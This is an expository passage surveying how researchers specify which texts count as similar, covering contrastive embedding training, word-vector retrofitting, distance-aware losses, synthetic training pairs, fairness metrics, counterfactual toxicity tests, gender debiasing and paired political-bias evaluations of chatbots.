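Many of these labels come from web pages, without anyone judging the pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list titles paired with body text, posts with comments, and questions with answers. A title and its article share a subject, but an answer need not resemble its question. A model trained on this mixture learns a single set of distances from pairs that are related in different ways.

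In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) took their labels from datasets made for a different task, natural language inference, which is working out what follows from a sentence. Annotators for these datasets read a sentence and write one that is definitely true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For "The bus is leaving the station", they might write "A vehicle is moving", "The bus is full of commuters" and "The bus is parked for the night". Gao and colleagues used the true sentences as positives and the false ones as hard negatives. They then compared the model's cosines with human similarity ratings of sentence pairs, and the last column gives the rank correlation.

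| Positives | Hard negatives | Match with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same sentence twice | none | 0.825 |
| "Definitely true" | none | 0.849 |
| "Might be true" | none | 0.829 |
| "Definitely false" | none | 0.776 |
| "Definitely true" | "definitely false" | 0.862 |
| "Definitely true" | "definitely false" and "might be true" | 0.853 |

A model trained to place contradictory sentences close together still reached 0.776. The annotators had written their false sentences about the same scene, so these pairs taught the model to group texts by topic. When the contradictions were used as hard negatives instead, the score was 0.013 higher than with true sentences alone. The gain on this test is small, but few of the test's pairs may involve a contradiction, in which case an average over all pairs would hide most of the effect.

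The inference labels are also an imperfect measure of similarity. "A bus is leaving" implies "A vehicle is leaving", but not the other way round, whereas the cosine between two sentence embeddings is the same in both directions.

The method in the first row of the table uses no human labels. The model reads each sentence twice with dropout, which randomly switches off part of its calculations, and learns to match the two slightly different vectors. Across seven sets of ratings, the average correlation rose from 0.567 for plain BERT vectors to 0.763 with this method and 0.816 with the annotators' pairs, so most of the improvement came from contrastive training itself. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the negatives, which push apart vectors that would otherwise crowd into a narrow cone. Making positives by replacing words with synonyms worked less well than repeating the sentence, so deliberately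 specifying which texts are equivalent doesn't always improve the results.

### Editing finished word vectors

Before contrastive training became standard, researchers corrected word vectors after training by using lists of related words. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, looked for new vectors q that stay near the original vectors q̂ but bring listed pairs closer together. Their method minimises

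Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

The inner sum runs over the words j that the list links to word i, and α and β weight the two aims. With the weights that Faruqui and colleagues chose, each step moves a word on the list to the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its linked words, and leaves other words in place. If the linked words "car" and "automobile" start at positions 0 and 3 on a line, repeating the step brings them to 1 and 2, a third of their original distance apart.

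The links came from WordNet, the Paraphrase Database and FrameNet. WordNet is a hand-compiled, dictionary-like database. The Paraphrase Database treats two English words as equivalent if translators render both with the same foreign word, and FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe. With the Paraphrase Database, vectors trained by word2vec's skip-gram method gained 10.7 percentage points on a multiple-choice synonym test. With WordNet synonyms, they lost 13.6 points on a test of grammatical analogies such as walking/walked. FrameNet links words as distant as "push" and "growth", and it lowered some vectors' scores on word similarity tests. The edit helped when the list and the test compared words in the same way.

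Retrofitting can only pull words together, so it can't separate "hot" from "cold". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added a list of opposites. With the distance d defined as 1 minus the cosine, their objective adds up three costs:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors are at right angles
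- for each pair of synonyms, d, which disappears once they point the same way
- for each pair of words that were close originally, any increase in their distance

The earlier toy vectors for "hot" and "cold", (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a cosine of 0.8 and so a distance of 0.2. As antonyms, they would start with a loss of 0.8. The third loss term keeps the edit from disrupting the other things the vectors had learned from text.

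Mrkšić and colleagues used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, and training took less than two minutes on a laptop. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in the GloVe vectors included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards, they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The table shows the correlation with SimLex-999, a set of similarity ratings that place opposites near the bottom. Paragram is a set of vectors that other researchers had already tuned on paraphrases.

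| Edit | GloVe | Paragram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Retrofitting | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Counter-fitting, synonyms only | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Counter-fitting, WordNet antonyms only | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Counter-fitting, all lists | 0.58 | 0.74 |

For Paragram, the entire gain came from the antonyms. Of 17 word pairs with badly wrong similarity scores in the Paragram vectors, counter-fitting corrected eight, including five that were on neither list, such as "cat" and "lion". The benefit is limited to similarity, and Mrkšić and colleagues did not expect the edited vectors to do better at relatedness.

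They also adapted the vectors to a system that helps people find restaurants. They treated any two values of the same search field as antonyms, so "Chinese" and "Indian" became opposites, as did "cheap" and "expensive". A dictionary wouldn't list "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, but the system has to distinguish them because someone who asks for Indian food shouldn't get a Chinese restaurant. The share of restaurant requests that the system tracked correctly rose from 72.5% with the original GloVe vectors to 73.4% with the edited ones.

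*Expansional Retrofitting for Word Vector Enrichment* (2018) points out that later versions of the method still depended heavily on outside word lists. The idea has returned in the training of text generators. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) pulls a model's last internal state towards the synonyms of the next token and away from its antonyms. Only about 14% of the tokens in its training text have entries in the dictionary, so the lists provide no direct information about the rest.

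### Unequal costs for wrong tokens

Ordinary next-token training is itself a contrast. Its loss, called cross-entropy, is −log P(t), where t is the token that actually came next. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) rewrites it as

loss = log [ 1 + Σ exp(h · u(s) − h · u(t)) ]

where h is the internal state, u gives a token's unembedding, and the sum runs over every other token s. The internal state plays the part of the anchor, the token that came next is the positive, and the rest of the vocabulary is negative. No wrong token is less wrong than another. If the right digit is 5, probability on 6 costs as much as the same probability on 9.

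*Regress, Don't Guess* (Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues, 2024) adds a second loss for numbers. This loss is the sum of each number token's probability multiplied by that number's distance from the right answer. The paper adds 0.3 times this sum to the cross-entropy. In both rows below, the right answer is 5.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Number loss | Combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on 5, 40% on 6 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
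| 60% on 5, 40% on 9 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

An alternative version of the loss compares the average predicted number with the answer, but this loss can be zero even when the model's predictions are wrong. For example, if the answer is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the average is still 4.

On a set of mathematics questions, the distance-weighted loss raised the accuracy of a model with 220 million parameters from 64% to 75%. On questions harder than those in training, accuracy rose from 37% to 43%. However, the loss measures distance between tokens, not between whole numbers. If a model writes one digit at a time and the answer is 50, the loss treats 40 as off by 1 (4 instead of 5) and 59 as off by 9 (9 instead of 0), although 59 is closer to 50. More recently, *HouseholdBench* (2026) found that the loss improved predictions of households' economic behaviour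 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead change the training target. They spread the target probability across tokens rather than assigning it all to the correct one, and each token v gets a share proportional to exp(−d(v)/τ), where d(v) is its distance from the correct token. With squared distance and τ = 1, a correct answer of 5 gets 56% of the probability, 4 and 6 get about 21% each, and 2 gets less than 0.01%. A model trained this way to locate objects in pictures scored 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Zausinger and colleagues object that a closely related method uses targets with fabricated uncertainty, because the answer really is 5.

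These methods work because people agree on the distance between 5 and 6. Chung and colleagues note that their method reduces to ordinary training when tokens have no meaningful distance between them. Words have no agreed distances, so someone has to supply them. *EMO* (2023) takes them from a trained language model and sets the penalty for confusing two tokens at 1 minus the cosine of their unembeddings. With the toy vectors, the penalty for writing "cold" instead of "hot" would be 0.2, compared with 1 for a word whose vector is at right angles to that of "hot". Training with this kind of loss passes on whatever closeness the first model learned, including the closeness of opposites.

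Training can also give credit for any word in a set of synonyms. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani's *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the original word and all the words that could replace it, and uses the negative logarithm of the total as the loss. If a model gives "placed" 20%, "put" 30% and "attached" 10% in "this sticker can be placed here", the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, while the loss for the set is −log 0.6, or 0.51.

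To find the sets, they took the model's 100 most likely tokens and applied one of two filters. One kept tokens whose cosine with the original word was at least 0.75, and the other asked a version of the same model which words would preserve the sentence's meaning. People only spot-checked the results. Models trained on these sets matched human ratings of sentence similarity better than models with ordinary training on the same text, but they did no better on common-sense questions. Random sets of the same size made the match with human ratings worse as they were given more weight, so the content of the sets mattered.

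In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) built a fixed list of 9,061 concepts that works for any model. Each concept is a group of interchangeable words. Two language models and WordNet proposed synonyms for a word in a sentence, and a third language model judged whether each would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar. For one sentence about sun safety, the judge kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" out of 43 candidates for "safety". It rejected "security", which it had accepted in 22 of 25 sentences containing "safety". But the list puts "security" in the same concept as "safety", so the first training step on this sentence still raised the score of "security" very slightly.

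After 50,000 steps, a small Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 42% in that sentence and "safety" 26%, compared with 39% and 34% after ordinary training. The method therefore made "safety", the word the author had written, less likely there, though on new text it generally gave higher probabilities to both the original words and their synonyms. Models trained this way beat all the alternatives in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment tasks. The method uses a language model's judgement where counter-fitting used lexicographers' lists.

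### Pairs that language models write

Developers of text embeddings also moved from human to machine labels, on a much larger scale. E5-Mistral, which Liang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was trained partly on about 500,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT models. The GPT models first listed possible tasks, then wrote an instruction for each one, a query, a text that answers the query and a hard negative, which is only superficially relevant to the query. Most of the leading models on MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings, have since used some generated data.

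*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba used a language model with 32 billion parameters to write about 150 million training pairs. For search tasks, the developers gave the language model a document and several roles, such as kinds of people who might look for it, and asked the model to choose a role and write a suitable query. The prompt also set the query's type, length, difficulty and language. The developers trained the embedding model on all these pairs in the first stage. For the second stage, they kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and added other high-quality data.

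That filter uses learned similarity to decide which pairs are good examples of similarity. It removes pairs that make no sense, but it also removes relevant pairs that the measuring model places far apart, which are the pairs that could correct its distances.

Texts taken at random from the same batch are sometimes relevant to the query, so a second, similar safeguard makes the loss ignore any negative whose cosine with the query exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1. If the positive is at 0.60, a negative at 0.75 is ignored. This protects unlabelled synonyms and paraphrases, but it also ignores contradictions that the model has wrongly placed that close to the query.

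In June 2025, the largest Qwen3 embedding model averaged 70.6 on the multilingual version of MTEB, compared with 68.4 for Google's Gemini Embedding and 58.9 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite the Gemini work as another example of using language models to write and filter training data. The models differ in many ways besides their training pairs, so the scores don't show how much the generated data contributed.

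Language models can also write negatives at graded levels of similarity. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 to write four negatives for each query, from highly similar to dissimilar. They then trained an embedding model on the easiest negatives first and the hardest last. Trained on generated data alone, the model averaged 64.5 on the English MTEB, compared with 63.1 for E5-Mistral, and it needed fewer examples. The prompt specifies decreasing similarity to the query but not in what respect, so the ranking depends on how the language model weighs different features.

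Such pairs are partly human-specified and partly learned. People specify the tasks and the levels of difficulty, while the judgment that a text is relevant to a query comes from what a language model learned.

### What generated pairs improve

*Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) tests whether generated pairs make embeddings better in general. The E5-Mistral data was not public, so the researchers followed the same recipe to generate about 500,000 examples with each of two Llama models. Adding these to public training data raised the average English MTEB score of every model they tried. One version of Mistral went from 63.1 to 65.5 with data from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Data from the 8-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 65.0 at a fifth of the cost.

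The researchers then sorted the examples into four types, by whether the query was short or long and whether the text it should match was short or long, and trained models on all 16 combinations of these types. A type's average effect is the difference in average score between the eight models trained with it and the eight trained without it. For one Mistral model, long queries with short matches, a format that suits classification, raised classification scores by 6.65 points and clustering scores by 1.19. Short queries with long matches, as in search, raised scores for reordering search results by 0.27 points but lowered sentence similarity scores by 1.34. Short queries with short matches brought no significant improvement in any category.

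Even in the categories that improved, most individual tests did not improve significantly. In clustering, for instance, the gain was significant on only two datasets. The higher average therefore reflects large gains on a few tests. A short query and the long document that answers it are relevant to each other without being alike, so training a model to place them close together can hurt its performance on similarity tests. The researchers caution that data from more capable generators, or a different set of public data, might give different results.

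### Putting the respect of comparison in an instruction

If different tasks need different distances, one solution is to specify the task in the model's input. Each training example for Qwen3 Embedding begins with an instruction that defines the criterion of similarity. The model encodes the instruction and query together as a single vector, but encodes documents without an instruction. The aim is similar to that of conditional similarity data, in which raters compare two sentences in one stated respect.

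Applying the instruction only to the query is practical, because a search engine can compute millions of document vectors once and reuse them. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for colour and the second for the type of vehicle. A text about a red car has the vector (1, −1), and one about a blue bus has (−1, 1). The query is "red bus". With an instruction to match colour, its vector might be (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the red car and −0.71 with the blue bus. With an instruction to match the type of vehicle, it might be (0, 1), and the order reverses. But an instruction can only select among features that the document vectors already record.

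Models also score much lower on following instructions than on other tasks. The multilingual MTEB includes search tasks in which the instruction changes and the ranking of documents should change with it. These tasks are scored on a scale where zero means no net effect and 100 is perfect. The three Qwen3 models scored between 5 and 12, Gemini Embedding scored 5, and several other models scored slightly below zero. A model that accepts an instruction may therefore still not compare texts in the respect the instruction specifies.

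A reranker processes the query and document together instead of using fixed document vectors. The Qwen3 version takes the instruction, the query and one document as a single input, and bases its score on the probability of "yes" compared with "no" as the next token. It can weigh different features of the same document for each instruction. But it has to run once for every pair of query and document, so developers normally use it to reorder a short list that an embedding model has already chosen. It can't recover a document left off that list because the embedding model placed it too far from the query.

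## Word and text pairs that a system is told to treat alike

Developers of a search engine pair a query with its answer to make the engine work better, but people also pair texts for moral reasons. If a content filter deletes the comment "Some people are gay" and keeps "Some people are straight", most people would call that unfair, because the two comments deserve the same treatment. To train or test a filter for this kind of fairness, someone has to decide which pairs of texts deserve the same treatment. This is also a judgement of similarity, but it compares the texts by their moral standing.

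### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition for programs that sort people, such as one that decides who sees which credit card offer. The condition, now known as individual fairness, is that similar people should get similar treatment. For every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are not. M(x) lists the program's probability of giving person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. One choice of D adds up the differences between the probabilities and halves the sum. If the only outcomes are getting a loan and being refused one, this D is the difference between the two people's chances of getting the loan. So if two applicants are 0.1 apart and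 one has a 90% chance of a loan, the other must have at least an 80% chance.

A strict cut-off usually breaks this condition. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, and to no one else. Applicants with scores of 599 and 600 are almost identical, but the first has no chance of a loan and the second is certain to get one. To be fair in this sense, the bank would have to raise the chance of a loan gradually with the score.

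The condition doesn't settle which outcome anyone should get, and a program that gives everyone the same chance of each outcome always meets it. Dwork and colleagues let the company pick whichever qualifying program suits it best. Two advertisers could use the same measure of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other to reach people with poor credit.

The moral content is therefore all in the metric d, which Dwork and colleagues wanted to be public and open to continual refinement. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, since they did not trust the company to choose its own. Ideally the metric would capture the truth about who is alike for the task. Otherwise it would be the best approximation that society could agree on. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the most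 challenging parts of their framework.

They also explained why simpler rules fail. Hiding a sensitive attribute from the program doesn't work if other data reveal it, as when a man's Facebook friendships reveal his sexual orientation. Giving every group the same overall rate of good outcomes isn't enough either, because a company could meet the target by deliberately choosing the wrong members of a group.

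### Asking people for the distances

Few people could say how far apart two job applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, suggest asking only whether two people are equally deserving. For example, an experienced recruiter may consider a much-cited machine learning researcher and a less-cited programming languages researcher equally strong, because researchers in machine learning collect more citations. The method links such pairs and learns a vector for each person, placing linked people close together and otherwise keeping people with similar records near each other.

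When raters can't compare people across groups, Lahoti and colleagues have them rank the members of each group separately. The researchers then link people with the same relative rank, such as those in the top tenth of each field. This avoids some prejudice, but it assumes the groups are equally deserving overall, which is often the point in dispute.

Experts can judge only a small share of all possible pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel to score a small sample. It notes that no sample can guarantee the condition for every pair, so it aims for a weaker guarantee.

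Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to infer distances between defendants from ordinary decisions about them. Twenty people in the United States who said they had served on a jury rated how likely each of 200 real defendants was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers treated defendants with similar risk ratings as similar. The learned distances predicted comparisons among other defendants better than plain distances between their records did.

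A risk rating is an odd guide to fairness, though, because someone can consider two defendants equally dangerous without thinking they deserve the same treatment. Participants also made very different bail decisions for defendants they had given the same rating. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% of them and others to none.

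### Swapping "gay" and "straight"

Pairs of texts are easier to produce than pairs of people, because a program can make them by replacing a word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used such pairs in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* to test classifiers that estimate whether an online comment is toxic (roughly, rude enough to drive people out of a discussion). An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The word "gay" is relatively common in the toxic comments that such classifiers learn from.

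Garg and colleagues call their standard counterfactual token fairness. A classifier f meets it if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every version x′ that swaps one identity term for another. The number ε is the largest difference allowed. They used a list of 50 identity terms that other researchers had compiled, so that list determined which groups the test covered.

They tried three remedies on classifiers trained with 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. Another added swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with the original labels. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, added a penalty to the training loss:

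total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss for getting the label y wrong, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The function g = log[f/(1 − f)] is the classifier's score before it is converted to the probability f. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to scores of 3.9 and −3.9, so the "gay"/"straight" pair would start with a penalty of 7.8λ. The penalty is zero only when both comments have the same score.

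| Comment | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty, λ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

With the placeholder, the comments about gay, straight and Muslim people got equal scores, but all three now counted as probably toxic. The placeholder did not replace "Christian", so the comment with that word kept a much lower score. The penalty brought all four scores down to the same low level.

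On harmless comments from another forum, swapping one of the 35 terms used in training changed an ordinary classifier's prediction by 0.140 on average. The penalty with λ = 5 cut this change to 0.002, while the added copies cut it only to 0.127. For terms left out of training, the penalty reduced the change only from 0.091 to 0.076, so telling a classifier to treat "gay" and "straight" alike did little for groups not on the list. None of the remedies noticeably reduced the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones.

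### Pairs that should not be treated alike

"That's so gay" is a common insult online, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, because the texts differ only in a group term but should be treated differently. A filter that has to score them equally must either let the insult through or delete a harmless remark. "Black power" and "white power" are another such pair.

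Garg and colleagues expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those comments. This didn't prevent the penalty from affecting predictions on toxic comments. With ordinary training, swapping a term in a toxic comment changed the prediction by 0.241 on average. With the penalty applied only to harmless comments, and λ = 1, the average change was 0.029.

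This happened because the classifier met a requirement about some comments by moving the vectors for the identity terms closer together, which left it little means of telling the terms apart in any comment. The people who specified the requirement did not want this learned similarity. The average cosine between two identity terms was 0.25 after ordinary training, 0.87 with the full penalty at λ = 5, and still 0.81 with the penalty on harmless comments alone.

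The classifier trained with λ = 5 missed more toxic comments with identity terms than the ordinary one did. It missed 83 that the ordinary one had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, and that none of the 20 did. This supports the researchers' explanation, but asymmetric counterfactuals account for only about a third of the 83 misses.

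Some philosophers doubt that swapping one group for another makes sense. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. Testing this claim requires imagining a Nora who belongs to another group but is otherwise the same. On many accounts of race this is incoherent, because being Latina has shaped much of the rest of Nora's life. They also argue that "similar enough" is vague, and that different choices of what to hold fixed can lead to contradictory verdicts about the same case.

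Garg and colleagues reply to this objection that they only replace words in a text and don't alter anyone's identity. I think this answers the charge of incoherence, since anyone can replace "gay" with "straight" in a comment. It doesn't remove the vagueness, because someone still has to decide whether the new comment is the same comment about a different group, and the asymmetric pairs show that the words alone aren't enough to decide this.

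### What the crowdworkers thought

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked people which pairs of comments deserve the same treatment. They proved that, for a classifier that gives definite labels, the condition from Dwork and colleagues reduces to a list of pairs that must get the same label, so they needed only yes-or-no answers.

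Researchers took real comments from a public collection of about two million and altered them in three ways. The first method replaced words using lists of group terms. The second, style transfer, used one model to find and mask the words that mark a group and another to fill the gaps with words for a different group. The third asked GPT-3 to rewrite the comment. In the main study, nine Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 720 pairs, 240 from each method. A third of the pairs swapped men and women, a third Christians and Muslims, and a third Black and white people.

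The workers had to say whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and not the other. They could answer that both should be treated the same way, that deleting only the first was acceptable, that deleting only the second was acceptable, or that deleting either one alone was acceptable. In the table, only the first answer counts as a demand for equal treatment.

| How the pair was made | Share of all answers | Share of pairs, by majority |
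| --- | --- | --- |
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

The majority vote hides much of the disagreement. At 85%, more than one worker in nine dissents on the average pair, but almost no pair fails. Two of the answers are also one-sided, such as saying that a moderator who deletes the comment about one group must delete the comment about the other, but not the reverse. Individual fairness can't represent these views because its metric has to be the same in both directions.

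Word replacement did slightly better than the other methods on this question, although it sometimes produced nonsense. It turned "white house" into "black house" and produced text that described Barack Obama as white. Most workers didn't think such pairs required equal treatment.

Dorner and colleagues had 100,000 generated pairs, far too many for people to judge, so they trained a classifier to predict the judgements. They started with some labelled pairs and then repeatedly asked for labels on the pairs the classifier was least certain about, ending with 5,490. For these labels, each pair went to one worker, who was asked what the average American would consider unfair, so the classifier learned to predict people's guesses about public opinion.

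The test set was 500 random pairs from the pool, each judged by five workers. Most of the five wanted equal treatment for 78.8% of the pairs, and 70.9% of all individual answers were in favor of it. Agreement was probably lower than in the main study because these pairs included swaps between different kinds of group, such as from a sex to a religion. The figures of 83% to 86% therefore apply to fairly natural swaps, not to group terms in general.

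The best classifier recognised 86.8% of the pairs that the majority wanted treated alike, but only 46.6% of the pairs that the majority did not, which were the ones Dorner and colleagues wanted it to find. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 66.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Its plain accuracy was 78.3%, slightly worse than the 78.8% one would get by declaring that every pair deserves equal treatment.

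The labels were part of the problem. Dorner and colleagues selected 500 pairs for which both the worker and the classifier had called for equal treatment but the classifier was unsure, and got two more workers to judge each one. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers disagreed with the first, so the majority now thought equal treatment was not required. This shows that one person's judgement is weak evidence in a doubtful case, but 47% is not the error rate of the labels as a whole, because the researchers had picked pairs that looked doubtful.

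Many of the exceptions the classifier found were pairs in which "boy" or "man" had been replaced with a term for a religious or ethnic group. One pair changed "You boys" to "You Hindus" in the comment "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" Workers often thought such pairs did not require equal treatment, because addressing people by their religion can sound mocking. A list of group terms would not reveal this, since "boys" and "Hindus" are both ordinary words for groups of people and the rest of the sentence is identical.

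The pairs did help train a fairer toxicity classifier. An ordinary classifier gave both comments the same label in 82.1% of the test pairs that people wanted treated alike. Applying the penalty to swaps from the earlier list of 50 terms raised this to 92.8%, and applying it to the whole generated pool raised it to 96.5%. Balanced accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell from 88.2% to 85.9%. When the predicted exceptions were first removed from the pool, the share of pairs given the same label was 97.4%, which was not a clear improvement. Most of the pool deserved equal treatment anyway, so even a perfect filter might have added little.

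Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes applications. All the workers lived in the United States, and they were neither the people most affected nor experts in discrimination law or hate speech. The researchers recommend collecting judgements from those two groups for each application, and again as language and culture change. They also mention replacing the majority vote with a rule that requires equal treatment whenever at least one person thinks it necessary. With nine judges and this much agreement, that rule would cover almost every pair, probably including the exceptions.

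Dorner and colleagues also selected the workers. After trial runs drew many bots and careless answers, they admitted only people who gave the intended answer on at least nine of ten supposedly obvious pairs. They had checked beforehand that most people agreed on those pairs. But such a test also screens out people with unusual views of fairness, much as the makers of word-similarity datasets dropped raters who agreed too little with the rest.

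### Taking gender out of word vectors

Other researchers tried to build equal treatment into the vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The title is an analogy these vectors produced, in which the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

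Their method needs a direction for gender. They chose ten pairs of words, from she/he and her/his to Mary/John and gal/guy, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and took the main direction that the ten differences shared. Call it g, with length 1. The first step, neutralising, removes this direction from the vector w of every word that ought to be neutral, and restores its length to 1:

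w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally far from every neutral word, such as "babysit". This can also remove a difference that people want to keep, such as the meaning of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" doesn't share.

To remove gender prejudice from a system's word associations, someone has to decide which words have gender as part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 such words, including "brother" and "queen", and called the choice subjective. They then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words and treated every other word as neutral, so any association it had with gender counted as a prejudice to remove. They discuss hard cases such as "beard", since some women have beards, and "rabbi", since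 some Jewish congregations have female rabbis.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" tested a method of editing word vectors to reduce gender bias by generating 150 she/he analogies and asking ten American crowdworkers about each. A majority judged 19% of the analogies from the original vectors to be stereotypes, compared with 6% from the edited vectors. When asked to complete "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the edited ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

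*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that neutralising mostly hides the bias. Suppose the first number in each vector is its gender component, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Neutralising turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both words now have a gender component of zero, the method's own measure of bias, but their cosine has only fallen from 0.87 to 0.80. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

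Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards "she" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "he", and had a program sort their edited vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Vectors from another method, which tries to confine gender to a single coordinate during training, gave 85.6% and 96.5% on the two tests.

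Some of the associations that remain after the edit are harmless. The words that leaned most towards "she" included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and those towards "he" included "teammates", so the clusters partly reflect topics such as babies and sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both leaned male but are close for a good reason. A test with first names gives better evidence of remaining bias. The edited vectors still significantly associated female names with words such as "home" and "wedding", and male names with words such as "salary" and "office".

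According to Gonen and Goldberg, the practical danger is that a program screening job applications can learn to favour words that men tend to use, and words close to those, even if it is never given an applicant's gender. Making one set of words equally distant from "he" and "she" does not prevent this, because the people who specified the equality named only the gendered pairs and left the distances among the neutral words as they were learned from news text.

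### Choosing the seed words

Both the repair and the tests depend on seed words, which are short lists of words that stand for a group or an idea. According to *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), researchers almost always measure bias with such lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered lists from earlier studies, traced their origins, and tried them on three collections of English text. They found little guidance on how to choose seeds. Researchers curate the lists by hand and often reuse ones from another context. The lists can also carry social biases and linguistic quirks that affect the results.

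Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowdworkers for words that are female or male by definition, then tested how well each of their ten gendered word pairs sorted those words. Herself/himself sorted 93% of them correctly and Mary/John 75%. The researchers didn't rely on man/woman alone because "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb. Combining ten pairs helps with problems like this in individual pairs, but it doesn't correct a bias that all ten share.

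Gonen and Goldberg took every word list in their association tests from an earlier study. The female names were Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. In the United States, these names suggest an age group and an ethnic background as well as a sex, so a link between the names and family words may not hold for women in general. Someone using names common among young Nigerian women instead might measure a different bias in the same vectors.

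### Mirrored political prompts

Companies that build chatbots now use paired texts to test for political bias. Anthropic has reported such assessments for each of its Claude models since February 2025, and in November 2025 it published its method, Paired Prompts. The test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens it.

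Anthropic designed the test set itself by combining common kinds of request with political topics, according to its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to the Stephen's Lighthouse blog post *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. The prompts in a pair are meant to differ, but the model should treat them alike, with what Anthropic calls "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". A pair fails if the model writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

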